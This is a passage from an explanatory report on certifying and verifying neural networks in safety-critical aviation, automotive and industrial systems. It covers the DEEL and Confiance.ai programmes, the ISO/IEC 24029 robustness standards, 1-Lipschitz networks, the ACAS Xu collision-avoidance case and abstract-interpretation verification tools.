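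A third approach estimates the probability that the network violates a property and compares it with a critical probability set in advance. Suppose this limit is 1 in 10,000 for the runway detector. With simple random sampling, the assessor needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below the limit. For a limit of one in a billion, the assessor needs about three billion.

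The draft therefore includes techniques for finding rare events, such as multi-level splitting. The assessor first looks for inputs that bring the detector somewhat closer to a mistake, generates new inputs from those, and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the overall probability of a mistake, so nine steps with a chance of one in ten each give one in a billion. The estimate depends on the assessor's assumptions about how perturbations occur in real use. ISO/IEC acknowledge that such methods can produce counterexamples but are not sound in the way that formal verification can be.

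The draft recommends two other techniques only for comparing networks, not for judging one on its own. One estimates the smallest perturbation that would change a decision, and the other measures the curvature of the network's output space. The draft also recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the output space is small enough, because in a large one a tester can easily miss the one sequence of decisions that leads to a collision.

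All the thresholds depend on the use case, and the draft sets no numerical limits. Its data requirements are more detailed. The assessor has to justify the choice of datasets and document how they were made. A dataset can consist of pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the same runway approach with and without haze. It can also consist of two separate collections, one from normal conditions and one from abnormal ones. Separate collections are often easier to obtain, but if the hazy pictures also show shorter runways, the assessor cannot tell which difference caused the drop in performance.

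## What did the DEEL project find out about certifying machine learning?

The ISO/IEC documents let each organisation decide how much robustness is enough. Before an aircraft or a train enters service, someone else must also accept that decision. The DEEL project studied what evidence could justify this acceptance, called certification, when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data.

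DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a French and Quebec project based in Toulouse and Montreal. IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute in Toulouse, manages it with the Toulouse AI institute ANITI and three Quebec organisations, IVADO, CRIAQ and IID. The project started in 2018 with a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. Its first phase ran until 2023 and produced more than 80 publications, eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners. IRT Saint Exupéry (2021) counted 75 people on the project in January 2021. Researchers and company engineers worked at the same site so that results would reach the companies quickly.

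A second phase began in January 2024 and is due to last four years. It still aims at certification and covers explainability, data bias, statistical guarantees, robustness, reinforcement learning and ways to fit networks onto on-board computers. It also extends the earlier results to text and to combinations of text and images.

### The certification workgroup

DEEL's certification workgroup first met in April 2019. According to ANITI's slide deck *Theme 6* (2020), it had eleven partners from aeronautics, cars, rail and energy, and met for two days a month. Companies and public bodies lent it experts for a fifth of their working time. These organisations included Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental, the railway company SNCF, the electricity company EDF and the DGA, France's defence procurement agency. Mathematicians and data scientists from DEEL's core team joined the experts.

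Certification experts and data scientists spent much of the early work teaching each other, since each knew little about the other's field. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) lists 48 teaching sessions. Claire Pagetti works at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, and holds a chair on certification at ANITI. The group then tried out its ideas on practical cases, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a camera that reads railway signals.

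### Why the existing rules do not fit

The workgroup published its analysis in March 2021 as a white paper of about a hundred pages, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The paper covers only systems that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service. Systems that continue to learn in operation would be harder to certify.

The main standards for safety-critical software are DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and EN 50128 for railways. They assume that engineers write requirements, turn them into code and check the code against the requirements. None of them includes activities for selecting or checking training data. The railway standard accepts AI only at its lowest safety level.

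The standards also treat software errors as systematic. A faulty program makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur, and a programmer can remove the fault. A learned model also has a statistical error that debugging cannot completely remove. This error is hard to reconcile with the rule that a large passenger aircraft may lose a function such as flight control at most once in a billion hours. A classifier that is right 99.9 per cent of the time and processes one image a second makes 3.6 mistakes an hour. Not all of these mistakes would endanger the aircraft, but someone has to identify the dangerous ones.

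Ordinary test coverage is of little help either. Software testers check that their tests have executed every instruction and every branch of a program. In a neural network, nearly every input runs through the same code, so testers can reach full coverage with a handful of images and still learn little about how the network behaves.

Delseny and colleagues looked for precedents among complicated technologies that authorities already accept. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, depend on data as neural networks do, but they have few inputs, and engineers have physical models of the errors in those inputs. Authorities accept commercial processors, which are also partly black boxes, in part because millions are in use and their faults are known, whereas a network trained for one task on one aircraft has no such record.

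The workgroup grouped the remaining problems into seven challenges:

| Challenge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | An error rate on a dataset is not a failure rate in operation |
| Resilience | A system has to recognise abnormal inputs and keep working after an error |
| Specifiability | Engineers use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully describe, such as recognising a pedestrian |
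| Data quality and representativeness | It is hard to show that a set of images represents the conditions of use |
| Explainability | A pilot and an accident investigator need different explanations |
| Robustness | Mathematical distances are a poor measure of how similar two images are |
| Verifiability | Proofs do not scale to large networks, and tests cover a tiny part of the possible inputs |

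The group later made some progress on probabilistic assessment. Pagetti distinguishes three kinds of statistical guarantee. The weakest holds on average over all the training sets a developer might have collected and all future inputs. A stronger one holds for the training set the developer actually used, but needs more data. The ideal guarantee would also hold for each individual input, but it would require knowing how likely every possible input is, which nobody knows for a camera on a train.

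### Robustness and the limits of proof

Delseny and colleagues use "robustness" for a system's ability to perform its function when inputs are abnormal or unknown, and for its ability to respond in equivalent ways to similar inputs. The second is local robustness, and they warn that any result depends on what the analyst counts as a small perturbation.

DEEL's researchers were sceptical of evidence that falls short of proof. Many defences against adversarial examples had been published, and other researchers had broken each of them within weeks, so a failed search for an adversarial example proves little. Robustness can also depend on the people who label the data. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as faithfully as they could, the accuracy of leading models fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet.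 They suspected that small differences in human labelling caused the drop. Proofs about small changes to each original test image would not have predicted it.

Formal verification appealed to the workgroup because aviation authorities already accepted it for ordinary software. The best-known example for neural networks was Reluplex, a solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had used to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks, for instance that they issue no unnecessary instructions to turn. Delseny and colleagues argue that if a proof covered all of a component's top-level requirements, regulators might accept less evidence about how the developer had built it.

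But they saw several obstacles to this. Somebody has to state the property mathematically, and no formula defines "pedestrian". Reluplex can handle only properties expressed as linear relations between variables, so it cannot verify everything a system is supposed to do. They also noted the inconclusive results of abstract interpretation and the effects of lower numerical precision on onboard hardware.

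The most serious obstacle was network size. Delseny and colleagues describe the networks that Reluplex could handle as having eight layers of 300 nodes each. The collision-avoidance networks actually have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 neurons altogether, so the practical limit was even lower than the white paper suggests. The workgroup expected practitioners to end up using techniques that work on large, complex networks, and one candidate was building robustness into the network from the start.

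### Robustness by construction

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. For any two inputs x and z,

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖.

The distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The earlier examples instead used the largest change in any single number.

Suppose a classifier with this property gives "runway" a score of 2.0 and "no runway" a score of 1.0. To change the decision, a perturbation has to bring the two scores together. The shortest way is to lower the first by 0.5 and raise the second by 0.5, so that both are 1.5. The output has then moved a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Because the output cannot move further than the input, the input must also have moved by at least 0.71. The decision is therefore safe for every smaller perturbation. In general, the guaranteed radius is

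(highest score − second-highest score) / √2.

To compute a certificate, the user runs the network once, subtracts two numbers and divides, without needing a solver. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) also stress that a certificate requires only a single run.

Developers can keep a network from increasing the distance between two inputs by ensuring that none of its layers increases distances. DEEL's open-source library, deel-lip, uses weight matrices that can rotate or reflect a list of numbers but not stretch it. Instead of ReLU, it uses a function that splits the numbers into pairs and sorts each pair, which can change their order but not their values.

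Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance. Computing it exactly is intractable, and the quick estimate multiplies the layers' factors together. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of 3, the estimate is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A gap of 1.0 between the scores then guarantees a radius of only about 0.00001.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss*, a DEEL paper, that the 1-Lipschitz constraint does not limit which decisions a classifier can make, though many researchers had believed that it made networks less accurate. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with exactly the same decisions. The team also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce random labels for the images in CIFAR-100 with 99.96 per cent accuracy, which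 shows that such networks can fit very complicated boundaries.

But dividing the scores also shrinks the gap between them, and with it the certificate. A useful network needs large gaps, and training for them lowers accuracy. Béthune and colleagues control this trade-off with a parameter of the loss function, the formula that measures a network's mistakes during training. With a suitable setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy, which they consider competitive, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Other settings gave larger certificates and lower accuracy. They also prove that a two-class classifier with the largest possible average certificate can get almost half its answers wrong, even when the classes do not overlap.

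The 88.2 per cent figure is for unaltered images. The usual measure of guaranteed performance is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) uses a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires a gap of 0.2 between the top two scores.

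That is a small perturbation. If only one of the image's 3,072 numbers changes, it can change by 36 brightness levels out of 255, but if all of them change equally, each can change by only about two-thirds of a level. A certificate for perturbations this small rules out some adversarial examples, but fog or a dirty lens causes changes much too large for it to cover.

### Replacing the tables of a collision-avoidance system

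The workgroup's most detailed case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it chooses one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It bases the choice on the distance between the two aircraft, their directions and speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous instruction. The designers calculated the best instructions for millions of situations in advance and stored them in tables.

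The tables take up as much as 4 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of working memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). American researchers had therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) puts the size of these networks at 3 MB. But because the networks only approximate the tables, they may sometimes advise a turn in the wrong direction.

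Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined networks with a conventional fallback. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train networks to copy the tables. Overfitting, normally a fault, is welcome here because the aim is to reproduce the data exactly.
2. Divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are entries in the tables.
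3. For each box, use verification software to find every instruction the network could give anywhere inside it, and check that the tables also allow those instructions there.
4. Store the original table entries for every box where the proof fails. This extract is the "safety net".
5. In flight, check whether the current situation lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

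If the verification software is correct, the combined system never gives an instruction that the tables do not support. The boxes also cover situations between the table entries, which tests on the entries alone would miss.

The study simplified the problem by fixing both aircraft's speeds and setting the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the tables in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. They give the sizes of the networks as 122 MB and 218 MB, and of the safety nets as 162 kB and 39 kB. On these figures, the hybrid system needs about 95 to 97 per cent less memory than 4 GB of tables.

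The sizes given for the networks look too high. A network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has about 13,300 parameters and needs about 53 kB, so 45 of them would take 2.4 MB, close to ANITI's figure. The sizes given for the safety nets also differ between sources, and in the text of the original study both are about 4 kB. The networks would fit on the flight computer at any of these sizes, but the exact memory saving is uncertain.

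ANITI later compared how much of the domain its researchers could verify for different networks. In the table, speeds are fixed in the simplified problem and vary in the larger one, which has about 36.8 million boxes.

| Networks | Simplified problem: boxes proved | Time | Larger problem: boxes proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 84% | 5 days | No result | More than a year |
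| Trained on adversarial examples | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Built with deel-lip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

In the ACAS Xu results, the deel-lip networks left slightly more boxes unproved than the adversarially trained ones, but verification was about ten times faster on the larger problem and almost forty times faster on the simplified one. This speedup is the clearest practical benefit of DEEL's approach in those results. How a developer trains a network can matter as much for verification as the choice of software.

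The fallback needs more storage as the problem grows. With the deel-lip networks, about 2.6 million boxes remained unproved. Storing two opposite corners for each, at four bytes per number, would take about 100 MB, a small fraction of the size of the original tables but many times the size of the networks.

Networks that agree closely with the tables on average can also make errors in the situations that matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues tested five of the original 45 networks. They matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations that required no action, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that required a turn. A safety net would catch these errors, but Boniol and colleagues, who also work in Toulouse, question whether the system needs neural networks at all. They compress the tables with decision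 diagrams, which merge identical parts of a table and reproduce every instruction exactly.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, still see promise in the hybrid design. They note that the Toulouse team did not publish the details needed to reproduce its results, and they released an open-source version for two simplified systems. Their networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of the data. The hybrid is almost a thousand times smaller than the tables for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. But they checked only the points in the tables, which gives a weaker guarantee than the Toulouse team's proofs about whole boxes.

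Damour and colleagues also wrote a structured safety argument with about 120 elements. In it, the tables are the specification, so a network's agreement with the tables counts as evidence that it meets its requirements. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau and colleagues, 2022) developed the argument further using drafts of a future aviation standard. Pagetti calls ACAS Xu the simplest situation because the correct answer is known in advance; there is no such table for detecting a runway with a camera.

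### A dataset for runway detection

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset for this harder problem. A team from Airbus, ONERA, IRT Saint Exupéry and the engineering company Scalian built it because few aerial images were freely available (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, *LARD*, 2023). Most of the images are synthetic views from tools such as Google Earth. The software that generates them has the runway's position, so it can mark the corners automatically. According to ANITI, the training images show 33 runways. The test images include synthetic views of 79 runways and real footage of 38, which lets developers check whether a network trained on artificial images works on real ones.

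The dataset includes a description of its operating domain, such as the part of the sky from which an aircraft may approach. This resembles the bounded attributes that ISO/IEC ask for in Part 2. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows the approach zone, adds hundreds of airports with several runways, and labels images by whether they fall inside the domain or an extended version of it. Proofs for image-based systems are less advanced than for ACAS Xu, and in 2023 ANITI still listed the formal verification of these systems as future work.

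### Links to the ISO/IEC texts

The documents show a personal contact between DEEL and the ISO/IEC series, but no direct contribution to its texts. Delseny and colleagues thank Ioualalen, the editor of the series, as an outside speaker at the workgroup's meetings, but do not give the date or subject of the talk. Work on Part 1 was under way before the workgroup first met, so the contact cannot explain how the series began. After that, either group could have influenced the other.

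ANITI's slides of 2020 and Pagetti's of 2022 list the standards the workgroup wanted to influence. They mention EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34, a joint European and American group on AI in aviation, and SOTIF, an ISO standard on the safety of driving functions. Neither set mentions SC 42 or 24029. The workgroup had regular discussions with EASA, the European aviation regulator, and one of EASA's experts reviewed the white paper.

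The technical content does not suggest a strong influence either. The white paper and Part 2 both cover solvers and abstract interpretation, but these were well known in the research literature. Part 2 does not name DEEL's more distinctive method, the 1-Lipschitz network. A company could still use such a network to prove a stability property under Part 2, since the network's certificate covers every input within the stated distance.

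## What did Confiance.ai build, and which industries drove it?

Confiance.ai was a French research programme that produced methods and software for building machine learning into critical products, meaning those whose failure could injure people or cause serious damage. It worked on how an engineering department could produce the kind of evidence that DEEL had studied, which a certification authority could accept, and with what tools. IRT SystemX, a research institute at Paris-Saclay, led the programme from January 2021 to September 2024.

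The budget was €45 million over four years, according to the press release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021). ActuIA reported that the state contributed €30 million through the Grand Défi. The partners presumably supplied the other €15 million.

### The founders and their problems

Nine companies and four research organisations founded the programme. The research organisations were IRT SystemX, IRT Saint Exupéry, Inria (a computer science institute) and the CEA (France's atomic and alternative energy commission). The table shows the companies and some of the problems they worked on.

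| Sector | Founding companies | Examples of what they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airbus, Safran | Collision avoidance for drones (Airbus); tools that run on a company's own servers (Safran) |
| Cars | Renault, Valeo | Weld inspection (Renault); measures of data quality (Valeo) |
| Naval and defence systems | Naval Group, Thales | Detection of anomalies in data recorded over time (Naval Group); detection of objects in aerial images (Thales) |
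| Industrial gases | Air Liquide | Counting bottles outdoors at night and in bad weather |
| Digital services | Atos, Sopra Steria | Components that a company can reuse individually (Sopra Steria) |

The programme began by interviewing its industrial partners. ActuIA reported that they were interested in AI but slow to adopt it, mainly because they had no reliable design process. The companies then supplied 11 use cases, each with its own data, models, constraints and objectives, and the researchers tested their methods on them.

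The state set the general aim of trustworthy AI for critical systems, but the companies determined what the researchers worked on from day to day. Four of the first six use cases involved images: understanding a scene from a camera, inspecting welds, interpreting aerial photographs and visual checks in a factory. The fifth forecast demand for liquid air. Only the sixth, collision avoidance, took a handful of meaningful numbers as input, the kind of problem that suits formal methods best.

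Safran Electronics & Defense installed the programme's software on its own servers because its work was too sensitive for a public cloud. Renault wanted to measure how factory workers felt about AI at their workstations. It also wanted to check its training data and the robustness of its algorithms, according to IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* (2025). Renault complained that the AI products on the market relied on services that would not last, and that some were far removed from what people in industry knew.

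Other organisations joined later. By October 2021 these included Numalis, the company of ISO/IEC 24029 editor Arnault Ioualalen, and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. By March 2024 the programme had 25 industrial partners, including 15 start-ups, and 17 academic partners.

### The method, from operating domain to monitoring

The programme's main product was an "end-to-end" method, a description of what engineers should do at each stage of developing a system that contains machine learning. A paper from the first year, *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), sets out a pipeline that starts with the domain and ends with deployment. Awadid, Robert and Langlois (2024), in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, connect this kind of work to ordinary systems engineering. Together,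 the two papers describe roughly these steps:

1. Define what the system is for and the domain in which it has to work.
2. Specify the properties it needs, such as robustness, and divide them among the whole system, its components and the model.
3. Collect, label and check data for that domain.
4. Design and train the model, building in the required properties where possible.
5. Evaluate the trained model against each property.
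6. Implement the model on its target hardware, integrate it into the system, and verify and validate the result.
7. Deploy the system and monitor it, so that experience in service can improve later training.

Engineers traditionally draw such a process as a V. The left side goes down from the requirements of the whole system to the details of each part, and the right side goes back up through the tests. Awadid and colleagues keep the V for the system but use a W for the machine-learning model. A W adds a second descent and ascent, usually because engineers check the model once after training and again after converting it for its target hardware.

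Robustness comes up at several of these steps, but engineers measure it mainly in step 5. Awadid and colleagues describe two techniques, formal verification and robustness testing. In the tests, engineers run the model on deliberately disturbed data and measure how far its behaviour departs from normal.

Because formal verification takes a lot of resources, the programme recommended testing first and attempting a proof only if the test results were satisfactory. This order makes sense because a test can find a counterexample that rules out a proof, such as a slightly darker photograph that changes the model's decision when the property was supposed to cover that change. But a model can also go through the robustness evaluation without anyone attempting a proof, and Awadid and colleagues do not give a numerical threshold for "satisfactory" results.

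Engineers then need to combine the results into an argument that the system is safe. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* describes using assurance cases for this. An assurance case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that are easier to demonstrate. For example, the claim that an inspection system is safe might depend on the claim that it is robust to blur, which a test report would support. The institute added the technique to Capella, a design tool for complex systems, so that engineers could keep the argument next to the design.

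Awadid and colleagues acknowledge that in early 2024, the programme's last year, the method still did not cover every engineering step. Researchers had evaluated each technique separately on a use case, but had not yet tested a sequence of techniques on the same use case.

### The catalogue

The programme also published a catalogue of more than 60 software components that it had evaluated. It had developed about 30 of them, and the rest were existing tools, according to *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) by CEA-List, the CEA's institute for digital systems.

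The catalogue has nine groups:

- end-to-end engineering
- management of data over its life cycle
- management of models and components over their life cycle
- evaluation of components
- deployment of components
- management of systems in operation
- robustness
- explainability
- uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a user can rely on a prediction

Robustness is thus one of nine groups, though evaluation and monitoring tools can also be relevant to it. Several of the best-known components deal with data. DebiAI checks a dataset for biases and compares how models perform on different parts of it. DQM measures, among other things, how well a dataset represents the domain. IRT SystemX (2025) reports that Naval Group and Valeo have integrated DQM into their own methods.

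A tool could be in the catalogue without being ready for use in a critical product. TADkit, which combines more than ten ways of detecting anomalies in data recorded over time, had reached technology readiness level 3 by 2025. On the usual nine-level scale, that is an experimental proof of concept.

### Renault's weld inspection

Renault wanted an AI system to judge from a photograph whether a weld was sound. A human operator inspects these welds because a bad one can endanger the car's occupants and the manufacturer is legally responsible. Renault had already shown that automatic inspection was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator checked the work, especially for critical welds.

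The *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a public competition in 2025, gives the most detailed description of the task. The system receives a photograph of a weld and returns "OK", "KO" if the weld is defective, or "unknown". It should answer "unknown" when it is unsure or the photograph lies outside the domain, and an operator then looks at the weld. The aim is to reduce the operator's work by approving some welds automatically.

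The domain has four attributes:

| Attribute | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 to 140 lumens |
| Rotation of the weld in the image | −10 to +10 degrees |
| Shift of the part | 5 mm, or about 100 pixels |
| Blur from vibration of the production line | "Variable", with no stated limit |

This description is close to what Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 calls for, but it sets no limit on blur. Without one, neither a tester nor a formal tool can determine which blurred photographs the system has to handle.

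CEA-List tested several models for Renault on photographs of rear-axle welds. Its software, AIMOS, uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output. Here the output should stay the same, because a slightly out-of-focus photograph does not change whether the weld is sound. The testers generated images with different levels of focus and exposure, within agreed limits, and recorded how accurate each model remained. They then ranked the models by stability. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* does not name the types of model or give their scores.

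These results come from perturbation tests, although CEA-List describes AIMOS as software that "leverages formal methods". The tests are closer to the statistical methods in the draft of Part 3 than to the proofs in Part 2.

The programme also used its tools to evaluate explainability and monitoring for Renault, and called this the first end-to-end evaluation of its method. Its 2024 release did not give figures or specify which robustness methods it used, so it may also have tried a proof, though none of these accounts describes one.

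Even without small perturbations, the competition's data left much uncertain. Only 500 of the 22,851 images of three weld seams show defects. A system that approved every weld would be right 97.8 per cent of the time but miss every defect. The organisers therefore penalised missed defects heavily, especially on critical seams.

Even if a system caught all 500 defects, and those were a random sample of the defects in production, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about 0.6 per cent of production defects. In practice the estimate would be less precise, because developers need many of the 500 for training.

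A formal proof could have covered the rotation angles that nobody tested. Part 2 would allow a criterion that the photograph of a particular defective weld keeps the label "KO" for every rotation of up to 10 degrees. Like any proof of local robustness, though, the proof would apply only to that one photograph.

More than a thousand submissions raised the competition's trust score from 30 to 85, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The score combines measures of missed defects, uncertainty, robustness, monitoring and explainability. The association does not say how much each measure improved, so the rise could have come mostly from measures other than robustness. CEA-List reported that Renault planned to integrate AIMOS into its quality control, but the competition page still described an operator inspecting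 the welds.

### Bottles, aerial images and drones

Air Liquide uses cameras to count the gas bottles it stores outdoors. It had trained its models mostly on sunny daytime images, and they made more mistakes at night and in rain or snow. IRT SystemX dealt with this using NeuralDE, its software that removes raindrops and snowflakes from images and makes night images look like day, so the models need no further training.

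IRT SystemX's *Boosting AI model performance in adverse conditions* (2025) reports that NeuralDE halved the counting error at night and brought accuracy above 98 per cent. If both figures refer to the same images, the error fell from under 4 per cent to under 2. Air Liquide now uses the software in production. This is a large practical gain in robustness, though without a proof. The software could also introduce new errors, since in removing snowflakes from an image it might in principle remove part of a bottle.

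Thales worked on finding objects of interest in aerial images. It added synthetic images to its training data, checked the algorithm's correctness, and used the programme's attributes and scores to evaluate and monitor performance. The 2024 release describes this work as initial steps towards industrial use. It gives no figures and does not explain how Thales checked correctness, which could have involved anything from ordinary tests to a formal proof. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a similar process for aeronautics, space, defence, and security and identity systems.

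Airbus supplied the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. It was the best candidate for formal proof, and DEEL had already applied formal proof to it. CEA-List used AIMOS to test 45 networks for symmetry. If a network recommends a right turn when another drone approaches from 30 degrees to the left, it should recommend the equivalent left turn when the drone approaches from 30 degrees to the right. Of the 45 networks, 42 were more than 95 per cent stable, and the other three were between 60 and 70 per cent stable.

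None of the four accounts clearly reports a proof. Those of the Renault, Air Liquide and Airbus cases describe tests or measured error rates, and the Thales account is unclear. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, because the programme and its members chose the cases for publicity, and a result such as "halved the counting error" is easier to explain than a theorem. But the cases fit the advice to test first, and most of the systems processed photographs, which suit formal methods less well. Formal verification was part of the method, but it was probably not the usual way the industrial partners assessed robustness.

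### What the programme contributed to standards

The Grand Défi had assigned standardization to AFNOR, so writing standards was not Confiance.ai's main task. But the programme had two agreements with outside organisations that were concerned with standards or labels.

One of Confiance.ai's agreements was with EUROCAE, whose working group WG-114 writes standards for AI in aviation. Under it, the two would exchange technical information and eventually propose common recommendations. The programme wanted its tools to meet aviation standards and hoped its work would guide future ones.

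The other was with VDE, a German technology organisation. In October 2022, Confiance.ai and VDE agreed to create a Franco-German label for trustworthy AI by 2023, according to VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022). The label was to make transparency, accountability, fairness, robustness and privacy measurable, so that companies could show customers how their products performed on each. VDE had already presented a German version, and its partners included Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV SÜD. Confiance.ai still referred to the joint label as a future one in March 2024, so the partners had missed their target.

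The programme also published a taxonomy of trustworthiness, with indicators for measuring it, in *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs for trusted ML-based systems*. Standards committees need such definitions and could have used these, but publication alone does not show that they did.

Confiance.ai's closest link to ISO/IEC 24029 is Numalis, the company of the series' editor, Ioualalen. Numalis was a partner in the programme while Part 2 was in preparation, so Ioualalen had an easy way to learn what aircraft and car makers needed. But Ioualalen was already editing the series two years before the programme began.

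The evidence that standards influenced Confiance.ai is stronger. Awadid and colleagues took the overall structure of their method from drafts of ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and AS 6983, an aviation standard, so that the method would be consistent with those standards once they appeared. They then added the practical detail that general standards leave out.

The programme's members describe a larger role. IRT SystemX claims in its 2025 brochure that it played "a critical role" in developing European standards for evaluating and certifying AI components, and that it sits on committees at ISO, CEN-CENELEC and AFNOR. The 2024 release calls the programme an active participant in recommending standards on the risks covered by the AI Act. The programme's final white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (Morvan, 2024), likewise describes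 it as following European rules and supporting standards.

These claims are plausible, since companies such as Thales and Airbus have many experts. But neither the brochure nor the release names an expert who represented the programme on a committee, a text the programme submitted or a clause that resulted from its work. The release also announced the partners' plan to make their method a global "de facto standard", one that companies adopt without a formal vote. This was arguably a more natural aim than influencing an ISO/IEC text for a programme that mainly produced tools and guidance.

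### The European Trustworthy AI Association

The partners announced a successor before the programme ended. ActuIA described it as a European foundation that would distribute the open-source tools, bring users together and help develop a European system for evaluating and labelling AI. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales spent a year preparing it, with money from the state investment plan France 2030. In September 2025 it became the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit in Brussels.

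More than 30 organisations had joined the association by November 2025. They include companies in defence, industry, services and certification, and research laboratories in eight countries, including Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada. The association took over more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools from Confiance.ai, and issued about 30 software releases during the preparatory year. Its standardization working group tracks current projects and organises contributions, notably to ISO and CEN-CENELEC.

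Research continues in a separate 48-month project on trust in generative AI and in hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with other kinds of knowledge. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* lists six industrial partners, including Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales, but not Airbus, Renault or Valeo. The project has about ten planned use cases.

For 2026, the association planned to recruit more members in Europe and elsewhere, add tools from those members, support users and contribute to standards. It still describes its offering on the matchmaking site b2match as based on the guidelines and tools from Confiance.ai.

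## How do the French verification tools work, and how well do they perform?

The main French tools for verifying neural networks use abstract interpretation, a method that French researchers had already applied to aircraft software. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 to analyse ordinary programs. The analyser calculates ranges or shapes that contain every value the program can produce, so if none of those values would cause an error, no run of the program can cause it.

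A shape that is too large causes false alarms, which engineers must check by hand. The Cousots and their colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris tackled this problem with Astrée, an analyser for control software written in C. It checks for faults such as division by zero and numbers too large for the computer to store. In 2003 the team used it to prove that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines, had no such faults. The analysis took 80 minutes and raised no false alarms.

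A neural network is in some ways easier to analyse than a program because it has no loops and allocates no memory, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* points out. But networks are large, and each layer mixes the values from the previous one until almost every number depends on almost every input. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban applies abstract interpretation to networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance. Urban works at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure, so there is some continuity with Astrée. However, much of the early work on networks was done outside France. PyRAT, the leading French tool, takes its treatment of ReLU from DeepZ, a method from ETH Zurich.

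### Zonotopes

Interval calculation was inconclusive for the small example network at ε = 0.1 because it lost the link between two terms. A zonotope is a shape that records such links by describing every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1.

The margin in the example is m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.7, and the starting input is (1, 0). For ε = 0.1, the inputs are x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.1b, where a and b are the unknowns. Then

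x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.1a + 0.1b

x₁ − x₂ = 1 + 0.1a − 0.1b.

Both lie in [0.8, 1.2], as they did with intervals, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. But the analyser has kept the formulas as well as the ranges. When it adds the two terms and subtracts 1.7, the b terms cancel:

m = 0.3 + 0.2a.

The margin therefore lies in [0.1, 0.5], so it is always positive and the decision holds. The same calculation works up to the network's true limit, which is twice the limit provable with intervals.

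The drawback is that the analyser has to store a coefficient for every unknown in every value. A large network can add so many unknowns that PyRAT merges some of them, which saves time but loses precision.

### Undecided ReLUs and splitting

Zonotopes handle addition and multiplication by a constant exactly. They also handle ReLU exactly if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input can be either, the ReLU's graph bends at zero, so no single linear formula can match it. The analyser then covers the bend with a sloping strip and adds a new unknown to account for the strip's width.

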